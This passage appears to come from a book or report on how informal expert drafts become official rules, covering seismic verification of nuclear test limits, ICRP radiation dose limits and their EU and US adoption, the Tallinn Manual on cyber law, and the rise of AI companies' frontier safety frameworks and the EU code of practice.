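Officials also misused the random error in the estimates. Seismologists described their method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less. The error is just as likely to make it look like 600, so a government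 planning to cheat couldn't count on a low estimate.

Seismologists already knew how to reduce this random part by combining independent methods. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is e^(ln K/√Z). When K is two, using two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and using three reduces it to 1.5. But averaging can't remove an error that affects every reading from a site in the same way. To remove that error at Semipalatinsk, somebody had to measure an explosion of known yield there.

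### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Each side would help run three seismic stations around the other's main test site. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC scientist, had conceived the project, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy, was his Soviet counterpart.

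Berger, Brune and colleagues record in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The same day, in a decision titled *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Soviet leadership instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement and would help carry it out. The project was private only on the American side. The Academy answered to the state, and no foreigner could have placed instruments near a Soviet weapons site without such a decision.

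By November the teams had surface seismometers at three places, and Soviet workers had nearly finished permanent stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. The Americans planned to lower high-frequency instruments into boreholes 300 feet deep, where they expected to detect explosions as small as a few tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the first year's cost at $2.4 million and describes the project's purpose as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. When a group announces its conclusion before collecting data, it gives officials a reason to discount the results, even if the instruments are good.

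At first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. Jonathan Berger, a leader of the team, told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*) that he was pleased with the amount of data anyway. The instruments could still measure ground noise and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the ground. In September 1987 the joint team also set off three chemical explosions. A recording made 255 kilometres from a 10-ton chemical explosion shows the blast clearly, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time.

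Seismologists had never had data like this from inside the region. Their earlier regional recordings came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, after the waves had crossed geologically active areas, according to a grant abstract on Grantome, an online database of research grants.

The Reagan administration reacted coolly. The 1986 newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* noted that it had refused to stop testing partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project, although the NRDC says that others in the executive branch quietly helped. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit possible station sites around the Nevada test site only if they watched a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring yield. CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb.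 The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets did not accept the condition, and the seismologists did not see the sites on that trip.

Congress was more receptive, and on 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC says its project contributed to the vote because some moderate members saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure shortly before the October summit in Iceland.

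### What settled the argument over yields

By May 1988 the charge that the Soviet Union had violated the 150-kiloton limit already looked weak. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over it. This is roughly what one would expect if both countries were testing up to the limit and the estimates had some error. For the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues calculated an average of 149.7 kilotons and a maximum of 161. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also concluded that the Soviets seemed to be observing the limit.

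This rested on recordings from distant stations, what geologists knew about the rock, and statistics. Almost none of it came from the NRDC stations. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Kazakhstan data to improve the correction for geology, and it treated calibration of the Soviet site as still to be done.

Only governments could supply a nuclear explosion, so they did the calibrating. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a test at the other's site. CORRTEX, which the Americans had promoted as the more accurate method, put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. Both governments agreed that the test had been within the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five past tests, but the US government refused to publish them even though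 Moscow had given permission.

In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions, which let outside scientists check their own estimates. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, and a British colleague had just estimated the sizes of 96 explosions at the Semipalatinsk site from distant recordings (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989). Four of the published yields were for recent tests that a Norwegian station had recorded well. Estimates based on a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust matched these yields to within about 30 per cent. The ordinary magnitudes scattered much more, and Ringdal (1989) found that they differed by 0.13 between two parts of the test site. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a difference of 0.13 changes a yield estimate by about half.

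In February 1990 President Bush's administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, with new verification rules attached.

*Советско-американский проект*, Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the NRDC project, credits the project with getting the negotiations moving and helping to show that the charges were mistaken. The second claim seems too generous, because others did much of the work with data from elsewhere. More plausibly, the project made foreign-run stations on Soviet soil look normal, though the Soviets had already accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk in 1979. The United States withheld the equipment for that station after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

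Van der Vink and Paine doubt that better data could have ended the dispute sooner, because they think the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used verification as a reason to do so. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues liked CORRTEX because time spent on it would delay a complete ban. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study and Paine worked for the NRDC. But their account explains why the official position changed so slowly after the government's own laboratory had found no violation.

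### Twenty years of official trials

The Group of Scientific Experts, another group of seismologists, had been working on a complete test ban since 1976. Sweden formally proposed the group that year at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body that later became the Conference on Disarmament. The group was an official body with a mandate from governments to specify an international monitoring system, and it reported to the Conference. It is a useful comparison because the NRDC tried to do the same work privately and more quickly.

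The Group tested its design in three technical trials. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes them as steps toward the treaty's monitoring system. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged measurements that analysts had read from their own seismograms, such as the time and size of each wave. In 1991 they also exchanged the digital recordings, so that one country's analysts could check another's readings. The third trial, which began in 1995, ran a prototype of the whole system, with stations sending data continuously to an international centre. Its 1994 design had about 20 arrays (clusters of seismometers) and 30 single stations. The planners expected this network to detect events as small as magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America.

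The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, has a monitoring system with 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney's posts. Only 50 send data continuously, and the other 120 supply recordings on request. The experts of 1958 had left open how to decide on inspections. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve an inspection, so inspections are not automatic and no single country can veto them. The treaty has not entered into force because some countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so, but most of the stations operate anyway.

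The Group took eight years to hold its first trial, and twenty years passed before its work became part of a treaty. The trials probably delayed the negotiators little, because governments did not open multilateral negotiations on the treaty until January 1994. That March, the Group submitted a 28-page report on the monitoring system and the third trial (Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, 1994). The trial then ran alongside the negotiations. If governments had wanted a treaty in 1985, the Group would have had results from only one modest experiment to offer. Experts who write rules for a product that changes every few years could not wait for three trials, but they could copy the first one, since exchanging readings takes little new equipment.

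### Planning a joint measurement

The heater engineers could avoid most of these problems with some preparation. Both laboratories should measure a sample with a known value, such as a bottle of air containing exactly 30 parts per million of carbon monoxide. A constant error would then show up at once, as the error in the Nevada formula did with Longshot. The engineers should repeat this in more than one chamber, because a correction that works in one may fail in another.

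The two sides also need to agree in advance on which instruments to use and which readings to exclude, and then keep to that choice of instruments. The Soviets could dismiss the 1958 Nevada data because the Americans had not used the seismometers the Conference specified, and they could dispute the averages because nobody had settled which readings to exclude. It also helps if each side writes down, before the measurements start, which result would change its position. If an official won't name one, measurement probably can't resolve their objection.

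The participants also need to decide whether to publish the results. If one government can keep them secret, as the United States did with the Soviet yields, outside experts can't check what officials say. An informal group can usually do all this for heaters, because anyone can buy them. It has less freedom when someone else controls what it wants to measure, as governments control nuclear explosions and developers control the AI models in joint tests. The group can still write the procedure and practise it on a substitute, as the NRDC team did with chemical explosives, and then ask the owner to supply the real thing.

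## Getting a draft adopted and checking what survived

Suppose the heater engineers have tested their draft and want a government to adopt it. A government can adopt it in at least six ways, which differ in whom they bind and how easily anyone can change the text later.

### Routes to adoption

| Route | Who has to act | What the draft needs | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A legislature or regulator that names the text in a law | A fixed, dated edition that the public can obtain | Everyone the law covers |
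| Agency guideline | An official with authority over the subject | Practical wording that staff can apply | Nobody directly, though following it is usually the safest way to comply |
| Licence or grant condition | An agency that already hands out licences or money | Duties that an inspector can check | Licence or grant holders |
| Procurement | A government buyer | A test that a seller can pass before delivery | Firms that win the contract |
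| Treaty annex | Negotiators, then each government that ratifies | Terms that mean the same in every treaty language, and a way to amend them | States, which must then bind their own firms |
| Code that gives a presumption of compliance | A legislature that has set general duties, and a body that recognises the code | A clear link from each clause to a legal duty | Nobody, but a firm that ignores it must prove compliance another way |

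A regulator that incorporates a standard by reference usually names one edition. If the engineers improve their test next year, the law will still refer to the old version until the regulator amends it. American federal regulators must also make sure that the people affected can reasonably get hold of the text. This is awkward for established standards bodies because most of them depend on membership and licensing for revenue, as Kerry (2024) notes in *Small Yards, Big Tents*. An informal group doesn't sell its drafts, so it can post them online.

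The presumption of compliance is mainly a European practice. EU law sets a general duty, such as making a product safe, and the European Commission asks recognised standards organisations to write "harmonised standards" that fill in the details. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard has met the duty. Developers can rely on the EU's code for general-purpose AI in a broadly similar way. According to Kerry, only a fifth of standards in the EU start with a request from the Commission, and European bodies often adopt texts from ISO and IEC. The heater engineers would therefore probably do better to approach a national standards body than the Commission. In China, where ministries organise the companies that draft standards, the engineers would need a ministry's support from the start.

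Governments can also combine routes. A ministry might first require the heaters it buys for its own offices to pass the test, and see how many models fail before it puts the limit into law.

### The official who carries the text

Somebody inside the government has to turn a private text into an official one. This person, called the carrier, finds a law that lets the agency act, estimates the cost, answers the agency's lawyers and decides when to submit the text for signature.

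The paperwork can be far longer than the draft. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and many other users of radioactive material, proposed new radiation rules in a 180-page document, according to Fortune (2026). The NRC also had to cover the rules' costs, their effect on small businesses and the environment, and its use of voluntary consensus standards. Engineers who hand over a one-page list leave all this to the carrier. They can help by attaching the reason for each number and an honest estimate of what the test costs. Briefing two officials is also sensible, since people change jobs.

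The person trying to get a draft adopted needs the authority to adopt it, or access to someone who has that authority. Donald Fredrickson could release the recombinant DNA guidelines himself because he ran NIH. The NRC's staff could not set dose limits themselves, and they spent about fifteen years trying to bring American rules closer to international recommendations that Europe had already adopted.

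### One recommendation, two outcomes

The recommendations came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental body of specialists founded in 1928. It is more permanent than most informal channels, with standing committees and numbered publications, but it can't bind anyone either.

The ICRP sets its limits in millisieverts, or thousandths of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose weighted by the harm it does to the body. (American regulators use the rem, which equals 10 millisieverts.) In 1977 the ICRP recommended a limit of 50 millisieverts a year for workers. In 1990 it lowered this to 20 a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year.

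The ICRP made the change because its estimate of the risk had risen. It uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe minimum:

risk = k × total dose

In 1977 the ICRP put k at a little over 1 per cent per sievert. Researchers later recalculated the doses that survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had received, and counted more cancers as the survivors aged. By 1990 the ICRP put k for workers at about 4 per cent.

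A worker who receives the full limit of 50 millisieverts every year from age 18 to 65 accumulates 47 × 0.05 = 2.35 sieverts. Her risk is about 3 per cent on the old estimate and 9 per cent on the new one. At a limit of 20 millisieverts she accumulates 0.94 sieverts, and her risk on the new estimate is just under 4 per cent. The lower limit therefore roughly restored the risk that experts thought they had accepted in 1977. Hardly any worker receives the full limit every year, so actual risks are much lower.

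The European Union's member states adopted the recommendation in a 1996 directive, which limited doses to 100 millisieverts over any five consecutive years and 50 in any single year. A 2013 directive lowered the single-year limit to 20. National authorities may allow up to 50 in a year in special circumstances, provided the five-year average stays within 20 a year.

European law made it fairly easy to adopt ICRP recommendations. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, requires common safety standards for workers and the public, and makes the European Commission consult a standing group of scientific experts before proposing them. ICRP recommendations therefore had a legal route to adoption and specialists whose job was to consider them.

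The NRC had nearly finished its own revision when the new recommendation arrived. It had worked throughout the 1980s on a rule that largely adopted the ICRP's 1977 system, and it published the final version in May 1991. The NRC says it kept the worker limit at 50 based on its regulatory experience. But the same rule included a newer ICRP limit for members of the public, first published in 1985. The obvious explanation is that the new recommendation for workers came too late to be included.

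Timing can't explain why the NRC later decided not to update its rules. In 2008 its staff recommended aligning American rules with the ICRP's latest publication, which had kept the 1990 dose limits, and in 2012 they proposed work on a lower limit for workers. The commissioners who head the agency let them update the methods for calculating doses but turned down the lower limit. In 2014 the staff asked for public comment and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most did not support the changes, largely because the writers doubted the safety benefits would justify the costs. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016, saying its existing rules gave adequate protection.

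The phrase "adequate protection" matters in American law because the NRC generally can't impose a stricter requirement on existing reactors unless it is needed for adequate protection or would add enough safety to be both substantial and worth the cost. Once the NRC had called 50 adequate, a limit of 20 had to meet the second test. American rules also required licence holders to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), another principle that the ICRP had promoted. The more ALARA reduced doses, the fewer workers a lower limit would protect.

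### American policy in 2025 and 2026

ALARA may now disappear from the American rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the LNT model behind it. Idaho National Laboratory then published a report that argued for ending ALARA and raising dose limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Energy Department removed ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 and adopted no direct replacement.

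In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC kept the linear model, saying the evidence doesn't support declaring any dose safe. It also kept the basic worker limit at 50 millisieverts. But it proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach" that ties duties to fixed doses. Employers would have to train workers who expect to receive more than 1 millisievert a year and monitor individual doses above 5, as they already must.

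Below the limit, a licence holder could argue that further protection costs too much. The American Institute of Physics reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. At that rate, a shield that spares ten workers 1 rem each is worth up to $52,000. The NRC says nuclear companies generally spend far more than this to avoid the same dose, and that ALARA gave them no clear stopping point.

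NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in an agency press release that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". The basic annual limit is unchanged, but *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) describes a new extension for individual workers. It would let a worker receive twice the annual limit in one year, as long as her five-year total stayed within five times the limit.

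| Rule (millisieverts) | Workers, one year | Workers, five years | General duty to go lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP, 1990 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| EU, 1996 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| EU, 2013 | 20, or up to 50 with permission | 100 | Yes |
| US, 1991, still in force | 50 | No separate limit | Yes |
| US proposal, 2026 | 50, or 100 with the extension | 250 with the extension | No |

An American worker using the extension could therefore receive in one year what a European worker may receive in five.

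The president's order, together with long-standing complaints from industry that nobody could say what "reasonable" meant, is a more likely cause of the change than new research. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to drop ALARA and double the worker limit, defending ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. Kriha and colleagues note that little new scientific evidence on the linear model has appeared since that review.

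Experts have criticised the changes for different reasons. Kathryn Higley, president of the council that Congress chartered to give independent advice on radiation, told Fortune that ALARA can lead workers to wear so much protective equipment that heat stress becomes a greater danger than the radiation. But she was concerned that the proposal keeps the worker limit at 50. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to changing either LNT or ALARA. He told AIP that all the major radiation protection organisations, including the ICRP, had reaffirmed LNT.

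The proposal isn't yet law. In March 2026 the NRC still expected to meet the president's 23 November deadline for its final rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But a September schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the date for the final radiation rule.

Even then, licences may preserve the old principle for a while, because deleting a phrase from a regulation doesn't automatically delete it from every licence that quotes it. Kriha and colleagues advise companies to check their licence conditions for commitments that mention ALARA.

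### The Tallinn Manual

The ICRP asked governments to adopt a new number, whereas the Tallinn Manual sought their agreement that certain rules on cyber operations were already law. Much international law is custom, which forms when states generally behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires it. Governments can therefore adopt a text like this without signing anything, by stating that they accept its rules and acting accordingly.

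In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, floods of internet traffic knocked out the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen, 2018) describes the Tallinn Manual project as partly a response to this incident. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, hosted the project, and Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, directed it. Twenty scholars and practitioners worked for three years on the first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, published in 2013, and agreed on 95 rules. Under each rule they gave its legal basis and described any disagreement within the group, information that the Asilomar scientists left out of their statement.

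The first edition dealt mainly with war, but most hostile cyber operations fall well short of it. A second group of experts expanded the manual to 154 rules, many of them for peacetime, and published it in 2017. *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* says that it supersedes the first edition and is written primarily for states' legal advisers.

This time the experts consulted those advisers before publication. The Dutch foreign ministry invited governments to a series of meetings in The Hague, where delegations from more than fifty states and international organisations could comment on drafts. Governments could suggest corrections without being asked to endorse the result, and the experts kept control of the wording. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily tell which changes governments asked for. The ministry also helped organise the European launch,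 Defense Daily reported.

### What states did with the rules

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, tested whether states had accepted the rules by studying how they behaved in eleven cyber operations after the first edition appeared. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They also thought a growing need to respond jointly to attacks might make governments more favourable to the manual.

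American statements from those years show why the answer was unclear. In 2014, after the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack that wrecked computers at Sony Pictures, President Obama called it "cyber vandalism", which is not a category in international law. Two years later he expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in the presidential election and referred to "established international norms of behavior" without saying which ones. Neither statement makes clear whether the United States thought anyone had broken one of the manual's rules.

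Governments have a reason to be vague, since one that calls an operation illegal will find it harder to carry out a similar one later. Their silence is therefore hard to interpret, because a state may reject a rule, or accept it and prefer not to say so. Efrony and Shany could study only operations that became public, and they couldn't read governments' secret legal advice.

Dates are a further problem. The Sony attack came more than two years before the manual's peacetime rules were published, so American officials could not have consulted them. One could reply that the rules only described existing law. But *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer's response to Efrony and Shany, opens with a recollection that the first manual was meant to state the law as of June 2012. (*Lex lata* is the law as it stands.) If states behaved differently in 2016, they may have been breaking the law or changing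 it.

Britain rejected one of the manual's central rules. The experts had written that a cyber operation can be illegal because it violates another state's sovereignty, even if it doesn't force that state to do anything. In May 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law contained no such rule.

Other governments moved closer to the manual. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that it generally endorsed the manual's sovereignty rule, citing it by number. Germany took a similar position in 2021. The African Union went further than the manual in 2024, describing any unauthorised access to a foreign state's computer systems as unlawful. France also treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but in 2019 its defence ministry expressly rejected the manual's definition of a cyber "attack" in wartime. It adopted a broader definition that covers operations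 that disable a system without physically damaging it.

The French statement is good evidence of influence that a count of endorsements would miss. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* uses the Tallinn process as an example of something that prompts a government to take a legal position and shapes that position. The French ministry had to decide what an attack was, and it started from the experts' definition even though it disagreed with it. Governments now influence the experts too. In 2021 the Tallinn centre began work on a third edition that takes account of what governments have said.

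### How to judge influence

When an official rule resembles a private draft, the draft's authors tend to claim credit. An outsider can check the claim in five steps:

1. Date the texts. Use the earliest surviving drafts on both sides, because officials may have seen a version long before publication.
2. Look for distinctive wording or numbers. Two groups could easily both write "appropriate safeguards", but they would hardly choose 100 millisieverts over five years and 50 in any one year independently.
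3. Find the carrier. Look for a named person who had the draft and worked on the official text, or for a body that had to consider it.
4. List what officials dropped or changed. This shows how far the influence went, and often who opposed it.
5. Ask whether officials would have arrived there anyway. Check what they planned before they saw the draft, and what governments without access to it did.

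The EU's 1996 directive easily passes the first four steps. The ICRP's text came first, the numbers match, the treaty required the Commission to consult experts, and the limits survived intact. The fifth step is less clear because Britain's radiation protection board had already advised in 1987, after looking at the revised survivor data, that workers' average doses be kept to 15 millisieverts a year. European governments would therefore probably have lowered their limits during the 1990s anyway, though perhaps to different figures. However, some of the board's scientists also sat on ICRP committees, so its advice doesn't show what governments would have done without the ICRP.

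The NRC's 1991 rule includes the ICRP's method of adding up doses and its public limit, but not its lower limit for workers, so comparing worker limits alone would understate the ICRP's influence. It is harder to tell whether the ICRP influenced the 2026 proposal. The proposal's extension for workers counts doses over five years, as the ICRP's limit does, but the numbers differ and the NRC would use the longer period to permit higher doses. The idea could also have come from inside the agency, since in 2012 the commissioners told the staff to keep looking for alternative approaches for workers near the limit. Crediting the ICRP would be rash without matching numbers or evidence of how the idea reached the NRC.

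For the Tallinn Manual, the second and third steps are simple when a government cites a rule by number. The fifth is very difficult because the Tallinn Manual says it restates existing law. A foreign ministry that agrees with it may have read it, or may have reached the same conclusion from the same treaties and court judgments. Records of what the ministry's lawyers thought before the manual was published in 2013 would help distinguish the two, but few governments publish them.

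Officials may also hide or exaggerate the influence of informal experts. A minister who wants deniability won't admit that her text came from a private meeting with foreigners. Another, having already decided, may cite independent experts to make her decision look more scientific. Dated drafts are therefore better evidence than speeches or memoirs.

### Why success stories overstate the success rate

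Even careful study of each case would overstate how often informal channels succeed, because failures rarely get written up. Suppose governments adopt drafts from 10 of 100 channels, and people publish accounts of 8 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. A reader who finds all 17 accounts will conclude that nearly half of such channels work, when the true figure is one in ten.

Those numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap like this. Participants want to describe a treaty they helped bring about, and historians want to explain it. A convener who needs another grant has little reason to publicise a draft that a ministry ignored. Confidentiality rules can keep a failed meeting secret permanently, but people have a reason to relax them after a success. Scholars have repeatedly studied the work on missile defence, at Asilomar and by the seismologists because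 it led to results.

Official bodies keep better records of rejected proposals than informal groups do. The NRC's staff failed to lower the worker limit, but anyone can trace the attempt through their proposals, the commissioners' decisions and the notice that ended the project. If the heater engineers send their draft to a ministry and nobody replies, the only record may be the email the convener sent.

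Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. They could take every unofficial dialogue that a large foundation funded in a particular year and follow each one for ten years, including those that met once and stopped. Efrony and Shany did something similar when they started from cyber operations rather than from statements that praised the manual. Researchers could also take a single document, such as the ICRP's 1990 publication, and check what a government did with each recommendation.

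Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as success. If it can mean anything from a new law to a better-informed official, almost every channel will count as successful. Conveners could make this research much easier by archiving dated drafts, recording which officials received them, and agreeing at the first meeting to publish a short account of the outcome, even if every government rejects the text.

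## How company AI safety frameworks became legal duties

AI companies wrote much of the first draft of the safety rules that would apply to them, because they had the models and employed many of the people who understood them. Nuclear operators, by contrast, did not write the ICRP's dose limits. The AI companies' drafts were called frontier safety frameworks. In these written policies, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Two years later, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such a policy and follow it.

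### What the first frameworks promised

A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It describes the general idea of such a policy, in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

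METR gave the example of a model that tests show could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer must stop every user, including its own staff, from getting that help. It also needs security that prevents anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because a thief could use them to run the model without restrictions. If the developer can't prevent this misuse by users, it must not deploy the model, even inside the company. If its security is too weak, it must stop developing further models with that capability until the security improves.

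METR wanted every policy to cover five subjects:

- limits: the test results that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections: the safeguards that each dangerous capability calls for
- evaluation: a procedure for catching warning signs in time
- response: what the developer does when a model passes a limit, including a readiness to pause
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word.

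Anthropic's version defined four AI Safety Levels, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*. The company modelled them loosely on biological laboratory safety levels, which resemble the NIH's P1 to P4.

METR described these policies as a first step and a testbed for later rules, and said it did not intend them to replace regulation. It edited that passage in October 2023 because readers worried that it could be read as offering the policies as a substitute. METR also expected outsiders to demand higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

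### Other developers and the Seoul commitments

METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Staff from these companies could compare methods in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023. The Forum has since published guidance on what a framework should contain. It works somewhat like an informal expert channel, but the companies that run it are also the ones a rule would bind.

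Governments became involved at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including China's Zhipu AI, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

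Each company chose its own thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds. But the laws that followed still left developers to set most of the thresholds themselves.

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the previous summit, in Bletchley Park, England, four developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide that access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany them. Later that year, the European Commission appointed him to help write such regulation.

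### How the EU code was written

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, who led three working groups, for the safety chapter alone. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the wider process (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Most could comment on drafts but did not write them.

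The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. By March they had removed the performance indicators that earlier drafts attached to each commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Removing the indicators made the code more flexible but took away numbers that an inspector could have checked. The March draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final code has 10, though the chairs seem to have shortened the list partly by merging items.

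The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's final text. A company that signs the code writes a framework and, for each serious risk, normally defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the company's current model has not reached. Before release, the company tests the model, estimates the risk and allows a margin for errors in its tests. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

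The company must also send its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, it must generally give enough outside evaluators free access to the model. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

If gas heaters were regulated this way, each manufacturer would choose its own carbon monoxide limit but have to justify it to an inspector.

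The process combined informal drafting with an official mandate. The AI Act called for the code, the Commission chose the chairs, and officials could have refused the result. But the chairs were independent experts who controlled the wording. They also criticised the Commission in a statement published with the final text, which officials would be unlikely to do themselves. They asked it to update the Act's threshold for covered models and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

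The official mandate changed how participants behaved. Companies had more reason to bargain over each clause than the Pugwash scientists did, because everyone knew the text would have legal consequences. In a press release quoted by IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, praised the code as "aligned with their needs", meaning those of AI stakeholders, but a sceptic could use the same words to criticise it.

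### Who signed, and what signing does

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing the code is somewhat weaker than following a harmonised standard, for which the Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity.

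By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list, although Zhipu AI had made the Seoul commitments.

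A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties for new models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

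### Measuring a model by its training

European and American lawmakers both decide whom to cover partly by counting the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so its presumption would cover this model. California's threshold is 10²⁶, which the same model would reach with about 42 trillion training tokens. California also counts the operations used in any later fine-tuning.

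A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but not its capabilities. However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. The chairs of the EU safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations within a few years.

Trade groups in California complained that lawmakers would miss dangerous models from small companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training its V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. A fixed threshold catches more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and misses more dangerous ones as training gets more efficient.

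### California and New York

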